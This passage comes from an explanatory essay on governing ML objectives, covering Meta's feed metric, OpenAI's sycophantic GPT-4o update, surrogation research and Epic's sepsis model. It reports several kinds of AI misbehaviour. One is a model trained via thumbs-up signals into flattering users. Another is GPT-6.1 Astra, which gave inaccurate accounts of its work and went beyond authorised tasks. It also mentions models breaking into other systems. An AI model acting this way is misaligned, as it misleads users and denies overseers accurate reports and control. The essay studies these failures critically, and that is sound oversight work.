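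The new two-hour limit is also an imperfect proxy, because videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it. PPC Land regards this exemption as an incentive to steer teenagers towards longer videos. Meta is not allowed to suggest such videos when a teenager reaches the limit, but an auditor who checked only the minutes that count towards it could still miss a rise in total use.

The settlement leaves Meta in control of its main ranking objective. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, but the personalised feed will remain. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* welcomes the limits but objects to what they leave out. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor will have access to staff, systems and raw data, but that most of its recommendations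 will not be binding. Meta must produce a corrective plan only if there is a material weakness in how it carries out the agreed terms.

### Who owned the metric

Zuckerberg was acting as the owner of the MSI metric when he declined to extend the 2020 fix, even if no organization chart gave him that title. He had introduced the goal behind MSI, had the power to change the metric, and had heard the case for changing it.

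Zuckerberg also had strong reasons to keep the metric. It had slowed a decline in comments that worried the company, and Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers. Instagram was under similar pressure. MLex reported that in a separate antitrust trial, Mosseri testified that "for us, growth is everything", and the evidence showed that Zuckerberg had pressed him in 2018 to meet Wall Street's expectations. Other AI companies also have to weigh growth against quality, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025. When a decision moves to the top of a company, the person making it can see all the goals but also answers to investors for growth.

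No one seems to have been responsible for checking whether MSI still served well-being. Data scientists ran surveys, studied reshares and wrote memos, but no published record shows that anyone had the duty to decide when that evidence required a review. The teams had to persuade Zuckerberg each time, and he reportedly judged their proposal by its effect on the metric they were questioning.

A more favourable interpretation is that leadership did its job. Zuckerberg changed the goal in 2018, and the company limited the damage for civic and health content in 2020 and went further for political content in 2021. Leaders can reasonably hear a warning and keep a metric anyway. But Meta has not published evidence that Zuckerberg weighed well-being separately from MSI, and it did not explain how it makes such decisions in its answers to the Senate.

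On this evidence, leaders should keep the right to define the goal and change the objective, while someone else monitors how well the objective fits the goal and can call a review. They would also have to agree beforehand on a measure that the metric cannot influence. If Facebook had decided in January 2018 that a clear fall in users' ratings of their feeds would trigger a review, that summer's surveys might have led to one before the parties in Poland had spent a year adapting to the new ranking.

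## Whether reviewers can stop a change that the metrics favour

Even if falling ratings had triggered a review at Facebook, its data scientists would have needed Zuckerberg's agreement to change the ranking. People who want independent review disagree about how much power reviewers need. Some would give them a right to be heard before a decision, while others would give them a veto, so that a product can't launch until they are satisfied. The "effective challenge" that US bank regulators want lies somewhere between the two.

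The difference matters most when every metric has improved and the objection is hard to quantify. OpenAI faced this situation in April 2025 and later published an unusually detailed account of what it did.

### How the objective changed

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

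OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers to a prompt, rating them with several "reward signals", and making highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The signals and their weights make up much of the system's objective. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was worth trying, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

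OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the scores are

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*
flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. Suppose two engineers each propose moving a fifth of the weight to feedback. If the company tests the proposals separately, the candid answer scores higher both times, by 0.74 to 0.66. If it adopts both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it thought each of the April changes looked beneficial by itself.

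### Good numbers and an uneasy team

OpenAI also ran *offline evaluations* of the combined model, scoring it on stored questions before anyone outside the company used it, and the results generally looked good. It ran safety evaluations too, but the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's experts also talked to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

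The company therefore had to choose between positive test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

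*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and the one that did best in A/B tests became known as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

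A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had seemed off to the team because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

This conflicts with OpenAI's account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. But the difference matters for judging the decision to launch, because a complaint about sycophancy is easier to investigate than a feeling that something is off. OpenAI could have tested for this by asking the model the same factual question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, and checking whether the answer changed.

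In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If the employees are right about return rates, that change might not have been enough, because HH also did well at bringing people back. A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 suggests that the problem is general. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the study's 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers about personal dilemmas and came away more convinced that they were right. An A/B test that measures which answer people prefer will therefore tend to favour a sycophantic model, and adding more users won't correct the bias.

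### A written intent that no launch test covered

OpenAI had already written down that it didn't want its models to be sycophantic. Its Model Spec, a public document first released in draft in May 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the February 2025 version called for models to act like "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise". Some of OpenAI's researchers were also working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But none of the tests the company ran before a launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022.

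The table applies the five rights and duties to the April launch.

| Right or duty | At OpenAI in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Define the goal | The company had discouraged sycophancy in the Model Spec |
| Choose the proxy | Staff who trained the model added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| Watch the fit | Researchers studied related problems, but nobody had to measure sycophancy before a launch |
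| Call a review | Expert testers could object, but their objection did not trigger further tests |
| Change or stop the system | "We decided to launch", in OpenAI's words; it has not said who decided |

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials of US enforcement agencies, asks OpenAI who was accountable for authorising the release.

OpenAI had earlier launched a version of GPT-4o because users tended to prefer it. When it announced that version in its *Model Release Notes* in August 2024, it admitted that it was still researching how to measure and describe such changes in model behaviour.

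After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good;
- let some users opt in to an early "alpha" test in certain cases;
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy to the launch tests;
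- measure better how closely models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches is the most important one for reviewers, because the testers were heard in April but had no rule that their doubts could outweigh a good A/B test.

### Who looks after the Model Spec

No single person seems to be responsible for OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. OpenAI involves so many people because, it says, nobody can keep all of a model's intended behaviour and its consequences in their head. That is a good reason to consult widely, but it doesn't explain who decides what to do if a model departs from the Spec a week before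 launch.

OpenAI announced revisions to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August and October 2026, with gaps of about six weeks to eight months. There may have been others, because it had said in February 2025 that it would stop writing a blog post for every change. Public feedback, problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products usually prompt a revision. The company has also compared the Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world, and changed some passages where those people disagreed with it.

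In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. This partly fills a gap from April 2025, when a model could depart from the Spec without failing a launch test. OpenAI treats such a departure as a serious bug, but it may fix it by changing either the model or the text of the Spec, which is sometimes wrong. A reviewer whose objection rests on the Spec would still want to know who can rewrite it, and whether they can do it just before a launch.

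The October 2026 revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's reasoning, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), is that tone should adapt to each user's preferences. The revision keeps a firmer rule on objectivity, which forbids the model from slanting an answer toward what it guesses the person wants to hear. A reviewer could still cite that rule against a sycophantic model, but would have less text to cite against one that merely gushes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version broadly similar to the old one but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. This would matter most to a reviewer who has to defend a close decision.

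Responsibility for safety reviews has also moved at OpenAI. In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was reported to be leaving and Saachi Jain to be taking over for the time being. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who is in charge of both research and safety. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Mark Chen thinks that safety staff inside the research organisation can influence a model from the start, instead of seeing it at a final check, but critics reply that these staff will be less independent and less able to delay a product.

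GPT-4o partly supports Chen's point. Someone who had questioned the thumbs-up signal when engineers first proposed it could have prevented the problem with little effort. But each change looked good by itself, so an early reviewer might well have approved all of them, and someone still had to judge the combined model.

### A launch that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. It had planned to release the model in October for complex tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

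Jain told journalists that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. But ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress and not to block launches, but by September 2026 poor results on such tests could stop a major release.

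This case is limited evidence about a veto for two reasons. OpenAI acted on test results, so the case doesn't show that it would hold back a model because experienced testers felt uneasy. OpenAI was also under exceptional pressure. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a string of incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and a request by Florida's attorney general for a court order against the company. The decision still had a competitive downside, though. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model on the same day.

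The delay was fairly short. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to mid-November. Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new Astra than originally planned.

A month after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI accepted worse test scores to improve a model's tone. On October 29, it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder set from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI published these worse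 results, as it had promised in 2025, but did not publish a comparison showing how much the flattery had decreased.

It is hard to say whether that was a good trade without knowing what users gained. A reviewer responsible for accuracy might have blocked the update, while one responsible for preventing sycophancy might have blocked the version it replaced. If both had vetoes, the company could have been unable to offer either version until someone decided how many extra errors to accept for a less flattering model.

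### Arguments over a veto

Supporters of a veto can point out that reviewers without one have the least influence when their objections are most needed. The testers' doubts about HH had to compete with figures showing that users liked it, and those figures came from a process that rewards flattery. Facebook's staff had the same difficulty with their ranking fix. People also tend to notice a new kind of fault before anyone has built a test for it, so a company that blocks launches only on test results will miss some faults the first time they appear.

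The main argument against a veto is that testers will often be wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault that does not show in the metrics. The testers object to 7 of these, but also to 18 of the 90 sound updates, so only 7 of their 25 objections (28%) are correct. A veto would block 7 faulty updates and 18 sound ones. It would be worthwhile if releasing a faulty update did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

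For a chatbot that some people consult about suicide or medication, a bad launch could easily be that harmful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases were not limited to the few days when HH was in use, and they don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises. For an assistant that recommends recipes, losing 18 improvements might matter more than a bad launch.

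The balance improves if an objection pauses an update instead of rejecting it. Suppose the company takes two weeks to build a test for the fault the testers suspect, and the test catches 80% of real faults and clears 90% of sound updates. It would block five or six of the 7 bad updates and about two of the 18 good ones. The other 16 good updates would arrive two weeks late. The test could also be reused, so the next objection of the same kind might take a day to settle. OpenAI did find a way to measure sycophancy, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* repeats the company's figure that GPT-5 cut sycophantic answers by more than two thirds.

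Even short holds add up. OpenAI's release notes list five changes to ChatGPT's tone or style between January and May 2026, so holding each for two weeks would have taken up ten weeks of that period. Much of the harm from a hold also comes from bundling unrelated changes into one release. HH came with improvements in science and engineering, which a veto would have delayed too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that bundling also limited the rollback. The earlier version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic, but the company did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. If engineers could remove one reward signal and keep the rest of an update, reviewers could block that part alone.

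Another worry is that a veto lets a few people decide, by taste, how a product used by hundreds of millions should behave. In a job advertisement for work on ChatGPT's personality, OpenAI asks for "strong taste for model behavior". Taste helps reviewers notice what tests miss, but people's tastes differ. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Four employees told the Times reporters that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October because the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goal in a linked memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

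If reviewers had blocked HH, they would probably have faced similar complaints, and the public embarrassment that later proved the testers right would not have happened. This is a reason to protect reviewers, but also to make them explain their decisions. A reviewer could be required to name the passage of the Model Spec that a model violates and supply conversations that show the fault. A reviewer who could only say that a model felt off would still get a short hold, but would have to find examples before it ended. If the dispute continued, it could go to a named executive, as with the support assistant's review board.

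### What a record of vetoes would have to contain

The public evidence can't show how much power testers should have. People know about HH because the objection proved correct within days. If OpenAI's testers had also complained about ten earlier updates that turned out well, outsiders would probably never have heard about it. OpenAI has not published how many objections its testers have raised or what share it overruled.

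Counting vetoes wouldn't be enough either, because nobody sees how a blocked version would have performed. The testers should record a verdict on every candidate before they see the A/B results, noting any suspected fault and how confident they are. The company would add its decision, who made it and how long any delay lasted. Three months after a launch, people who did not know the verdict would examine a sample of conversations for serious faults.

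The company could learn how often the testers were wrong from updates that launched despite an objection, and what they missed from updates they approved. It could test blocked versions without exposing users to them by having outside graders compare the blocked versions' stored answers with those of the version it kept. OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, too few to estimate an error rate, but it makes many candidates for each update and could include them all.

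If testers' objections predicted faults that the metrics missed, and managers regularly overruled them, the case for a veto would be strong. If the objections were no better than chance, an advisory role would be enough, and even that might not be justified. A record of their objections might also show that testers were good at spotting flattery but poor at judging accuracy, in which case the company could let them block a launch over flattery but only advise on accuracy.

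## Whether people judged by a metric can judge the metric

A record of objections would show how often managers overrule testers who turn out to be right, but not why. A manager may know that a metric is misleading and follow it anyway because a bonus depends on it. Or the manager may have stopped noticing that the metric and the goal are different, which is called surrogation. Removing the bonus should fix the first problem fairly quickly, but it may do little to change the mind of a manager who believes that every closed ticket means a problem was solved.

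Product ownership makes sense only if owners can still tell a metric from its goal, and advocates of independent review assume that they often can't or won't. Experiments in management accounting bear on both assumptions.

### Pay on one measure or several

In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. It was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common when it depended on several. They explain this by "attribute substitution", the habit of answering an easy question in place of a hard one. It is hard to judge whether customers are satisfied but easy to see whether a survey score went up, and a bonus tied to the score keeps managers' attention on it.

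The measures have to represent the same goal. A product manager's bonus might depend on closure rate and cost per ticket, neither of which shows whether customers got help. Adding the share of tickets that an audit finds were solved would fit the finding better, and would also change the manager's financial interest. Suppose a new version of the support assistant would raise the closure rate by 2 points and lower the audited share by 5. The manager would gain $200 by releasing it if the bonus paid $100 a point for closure rate alone, but would lose $150 if it paid $50 a point for each of these two measures.

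In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) tested pay in a more concrete setting. Eighty people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played the general manager of a city's water treatment plant. A consultant offered nine cheaper ways to treat the water. All were within the acceptable range, but bigger savings meant lower quality, and the scenario included a warning that poorer water could seriously affect very old, very young or ill residents. About half the participants received a fixed $5, and the rest received 20% of the plant's savings. Akinyele also varied the description of the city council. The table gives the average option chosen, with higher numbers meaning more savings and worse water.

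| Description of the council | Fixed pay | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid, wants savings regardless of the consultant's warning | 4.85 | 7.20 |
| Flexible, wants savings but considers the warning | 4.26 | 6.76 |
| Both groups together | 4.56 | 6.98 |

The gap between the pay schemes is large, at about one standard deviation, but with so few people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.5 options. The council's attitude made no significant difference. That is discouraging for leaders who hope to offset a bonus by telling staff to put customers first, but Akinyele concedes that participants may not have absorbed a culture they had only read about.

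The experiment can't separate surrogation from self-interest. A participant who knew that savings were not the same as safe water could still have chosen option nine for the money. Either way, a company has good reason not to let a reviewer's bonus depend on the verdict.

### Surrogation without pay

A fixed salary may not stop an outside reviewer from surrogating, or treating the metric as if it were the goal. *Surrogation*, apparently an early version of *Surrogation fundamentals* (2022) by Black, Meservy and colleagues, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay didn't depend on it. The paper also found support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

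This weakens the case for independent review, which rests mainly on incentives. A board member who has no stake in the result but sees a 70% closure rate every quarter may still come to think of it as the share of customers helped.

Extra effort may help reviewers avoid confusing a metric with the goal it stands for. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (Black et al., 2024) found that greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This is only a correlation, and people who already see the gap between a measure and a goal may take longer to answer. But slowing reviewers down is easy to try. The support assistant's board could read its 20 conversations and write down how many customers got help before seeing the closure rate.

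### Taking part in choosing the goal

In another study, published in 2013, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who helped to choose a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. Akinyele notes that deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not necessarily help. In an article quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Don’t Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, Tayler and a co-author warn companies that briefings and signs about the strategy are not enough, and advise involving people in developing it. That advice is looser than the experimental result, since a company could follow it by asking staff for their views and still leave them out of the decision.

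The finding supports giving a metric's owner a real say over the intent. It is less informative about the choice of proxy, because the managers in the experiment chose a strategy rather than a measure. Someone who picked the closure rate may understand its faults unusually well but also be embarrassed by them.

It also complicates the earlier argument about turnover. A new product manager has no past successes to defend, but inherits a goal that somebody else chose and a number that is much easier to grasp than the goal. As a precaution, each new owner could confirm or rewrite the intent in the metric register before taking on any targets. Data scientists who receive a dataset and a request to predict something accurately are in a similar position to the new manager. Helping to define a goal doesn't guarantee that people will keep it in mind, though. CarCorp's analysts had helped to define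 a good lead, but one of them still later described the project as a problem of telling credit scores apart.

Freedom to adjust the measures may help as well. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* compares surrogation to treating a daily step count as the whole of health and ignoring nutrition, posture and mental health. It describes a product innovation experiment by Wang, Cheng and Chang, *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023). In the experiment, building flexibility into the measurement system reduced surrogation when the business environment was more changeable and investment decisions had opportunity costs. Many ML teams work under both conditions, since their products change often and engineers working on one version can't work on another. But an owner with a flexible metric can drop it as soon as it starts to look bad, so changes still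 need a notice period and a written reason.

### Asking owners to explain their choices

Researchers also use the term "operational distortion" for working to raise a measure instead of the performance it represents. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* illustrates it with support technicians who concentrate on tickets closed per shift, although their employer wants fast, reliable fixes. It cites Jeremiah Bentley (2019), who found that distortion falls when people have to explain their choices in writing.

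The benefit probably depends on what they have to explain. In Quartz's *Why metrics plus accountability doesn’t always equal success*, a manager at the email marketing company Mailchimp describes asking product teams why they expected their work to move their measures, whether it did, and what they learned. The manager saw teams' behaviour improve. But a team can answer these questions without considering whether its measures are the right ones, and the support assistant's team could have answered them well throughout its year of decline. A better question for an owner would be how the company would find out if the measure rose while customers became worse off.

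Who reads the explanation may also matter. In a conference abstract published by the American Accounting Association (2026), Abdel-Rahim, Lill and Kuang report two experiments in which employees submitted more honest budgets when a manager had the authority to reject them. That supports sending the owner's explanation to someone who can refuse a release. However, Sabel and colleagues found that monitoring reduced misreporting but also effort, particularly among office workers.

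An abstract by Hills, Hribar and Krupa reports that operational misconduct rose at US insurers, especially complex firms, after new rules required insurers to assess their own risks systematically. The researchers think managers had been cautious partly because they were unsure of the penalties, and that better information let them estimate those penalties more precisely. Making owners list the ways a metric can fail could similarly teach them how to raise the number without helping anyone, so somebody outside the team should read the list too.

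### Combining ownership with outside review

The findings on participation and pay conflict when they apply to the same person. An owner who helped choose the goal is more likely to keep it in mind, but an owner whose bonus depends on the metric has the most to lose by reporting that it has failed. An outsider loses nothing by reporting a failure, but didn't choose the goal and may take the metric at face value.

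A company can respect both findings by dividing up the work.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the intent | The owner and the people who use the metric, as part of the actual decision | Choosing a strategy reduced surrogation, but discussing it was not enough |
| Measure the real outcome | Someone outside the team, on a fixed salary | The result can't affect this person's pay |
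| Explain the metric's performance | The owner, in writing, before seeing the outsider's conclusion | Written explanations reduced distortion |
| Judge whether the metric still fits | A reviewer who reads individual cases before seeing the metric | The presence of a measure can mislead outsiders too |
| Propose a replacement | The owner, with a data scientist | They know the product and the data |

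The company would also have to change the owner's bonus. It could base the bonus on several measures of the same goal, including the audited outcome. The audit would then become a target itself, which is another reason to have someone outside the team grade the tickets. Alternatively, whenever a review begins, the company could freeze the metric-based part of the bonus at its average for the past year, so that the owner loses no money by answering honestly. Owners might then call for a review just before a bad quarter, so the freeze should apply only to scheduled reviews and those triggered by an audit.

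Dropping metrics altogether would be an overreaction. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* argues that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics. Even Jerry Muller, the critic it answers, objects to "excessive measurement and inappropriate measurement" rather than to measurement itself.

### From the laboratory to ML teams

No published surrogation experiment seems to have tested data scientists, or product managers reviewing a model's objective. Akinyele's participants made one decision about an imaginary city for a few dollars. A product manager may work with a metric for years and be promoted because of it, which would probably make surrogation worse. But data scientists learn that a label is only a stand-in for the real goal, and colleagues can object to a bad decision, both of which could make it weaker. The size of the effect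 in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its size in a company.

The water task was easier than most real reviews in one respect, because participants could see the savings and the loss of quality side by side. The support assistant's manager saw a closure rate but had no figure for solved tickets.

*Students as Surrogates for Managers* addresses a similar doubt about experiments that use students. It compares the results of an experiment on senior managers making accounting decisions with results from students. It rejects any general rule that students are or are not suitable, and considers whether using them would lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. To find that out for surrogation, someone would have to run the same task with ML teams.

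Newer experiments with AI come closer to these teams' working conditions, but they measure creativity. In the American Accounting Association's collection, Fumagalli reports that people were less creative when an AI system evaluated them instead of a person, but only if it gave numerical scores that affected their rewards. Mao, Bol and colleagues found that people submitted more and better ideas to an AI evaluator. Liu and Bol had people develop proposals with AI's help and paid them either for novelty or for overall quality. Those paid for novelty produced better proposals overall, and their proposals were no less feasible or clear, apparently because the AI already helped with both. Paying for one narrow quality can therefore work when something else maintains the other qualities, as long as someone checks that it does.

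*Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* offers some evidence from an ordinary workplace. It analyses an experiment at a car repair firm that gave its mechanics detailed checklists and monitored their use. Revenue was 20% higher, equivalent to the effect of a 10% increase in commission. The study also found signs that mechanics gamed their performance pay, so the problem isn't confined to the laboratory. Revenue is itself a proxy, since it also rises when mechanics sell unneeded repairs.

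### A field test

Akinyele suggests field experiments as a next step, and *Field Experiments in Managerial Accounting Research* explains that they allow confident claims about cause and effect in real organisations. In *Incentive Redesign and Collaboration in Organizations* (2017), Lee and Puranam studied a company that had unintentionally created such an experiment by introducing a new incentive system in random order, so changing people's pay at random is less impractical than it sounds.

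To compare owners with outsiders, several companies could pool 200 metrics that steer ML systems, each with a different owner. The test would run as follows:

1. An audit team measures the real outcome behind each metric and seals the result. The companies agree beforehand on what counts as a failing metric.
2. The owner and an outsider review the metric separately, using the same file, and each decides whether to keep, change or retire it.
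3. A coin toss determines whose decision the company follows. The audit team breaks the seal early only if people are coming to serious harm.
4. For a randomly chosen half of the owners, the company freezes the part of their bonus that depends on the metric.
5. A year later, the audit team measures the real outcomes again.

The main result would be the share of failing metrics that owners and outsiders each caught. The companies would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who marked every metric as failing would catch all the failures. If a third of the metrics are failing, and owners catch 40% of these while outsiders catch 65%, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one person reviewed each metric, the same chance would require about 370 metrics. The effect of pay would be harder to establish, because with 200 metrics the test could reliably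 detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 40% to about 75% in the share of failing metrics that owners catch.

Owners might be more candid if they knew that an outsider was examining the same metric. Adding a group of metrics that owners review alone would give a rough idea of how much this matters. The audited outcome could also be a poor guide to what happens later, so the companies should keep a holdout group for the whole year for a handful of the products. Sigerson and colleagues recommend long experiments of this kind.

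| Result | Likely explanation | What a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Owners miss more failures than outsiders, but only when their bonus depends on the metric | Pay distorts their judgement | Let owners review, and separate the review from their pay |
| Owners miss more failures even with a frozen bonus | Habit, or attachment to past decisions | Give the review to outsiders |
| Outsiders miss more failures | They don't know the product or its users well enough | Let owners review, with an outside audit |
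| Both miss most failures | The metric misleads everyone who sees it, or the file lacks the right evidence | Change what reviewers see before changing who they are |

A company with only thirty metrics could try a smaller version using old cases. It would collect files on past metrics whose outcomes it now knows, remove those outcomes, and ask current product managers and outside reviewers to judge each metric. Nobody's bonus would be at stake, so this couldn't test the effect of pay, but the company could find out within a few weeks whether either group can recognise a failing metric.

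## Who can revisit an objective that a vendor set

Even if a company uses such an exercise to find an owner who reliably spots failing metrics, it may be unable to fix a model that another company trained. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a company's choice of language model vendor partly determines which trade-offs it can still make for itself. Bank regulators in the US and India nevertheless expect banks to manage the risks of the models they buy.

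These positions conflict less than they seem, because a bought model usually has two objectives. The vendor trains the model to predict or increase one quantity, and the buyer uses another to choose a version, set an alert threshold or decide whether to keep the model. A widely used hospital model shows how much a buyer can do with its own objective when the vendor's is wrong.

### What Epic's first sepsis model predicted

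Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure that a patient is developing it. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about 12%, were sepsis cases. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 flagged stays.

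The study also reported the model's *AUC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat a patient could raise that patient's score. The Michigan team used a definition closer to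 the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

Singh thought that Epic had used a definition with little clinical value, not that it had made a mistake in its analysis. A hospital buys such a model to catch cases its staff would otherwise miss or find late, and Epic's label couldn't show whether the model did that. The US health-care algorithm had a similar fault, because its label, cost, also depended on the care patients had received.

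Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers could find information about the model's accuracy and training on its customer website. A hospital with enough data scientists could also test the model on its own patients, as Michigan did. If the hospital disliked the result, it could raise the alert threshold or switch the model off, but it could not change the label the model was trained to predict.

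### A new definition and local training

Epic replaced the label in a second version, released in 2022. It told Becker's that it had begun the revision in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study can't have prompted it. The new label follows Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ dysfunction in patients with a suspected infection. Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model, but the definition appeared in 2016, two years before Epic released that model, so hospitals received a label that was already out of date.

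Epic also said that doctors from leading health-care organisations had helped it choose the new definition, so some customers did influence the objective, though only by advising the vendor.

The second version also lets each hospital train the model on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US, did this. Epic fixed the type of model, its inputs and its technical settings. The hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits, with Sepsis-3 as the label. Local training can correct for differences between hospitals, and repeating it could correct for drift, but it does not change the objective that the vendor set.

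The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Epic had changed the label and the type of model and added local training, which all four health systems used, so the study can't show which change helped most.

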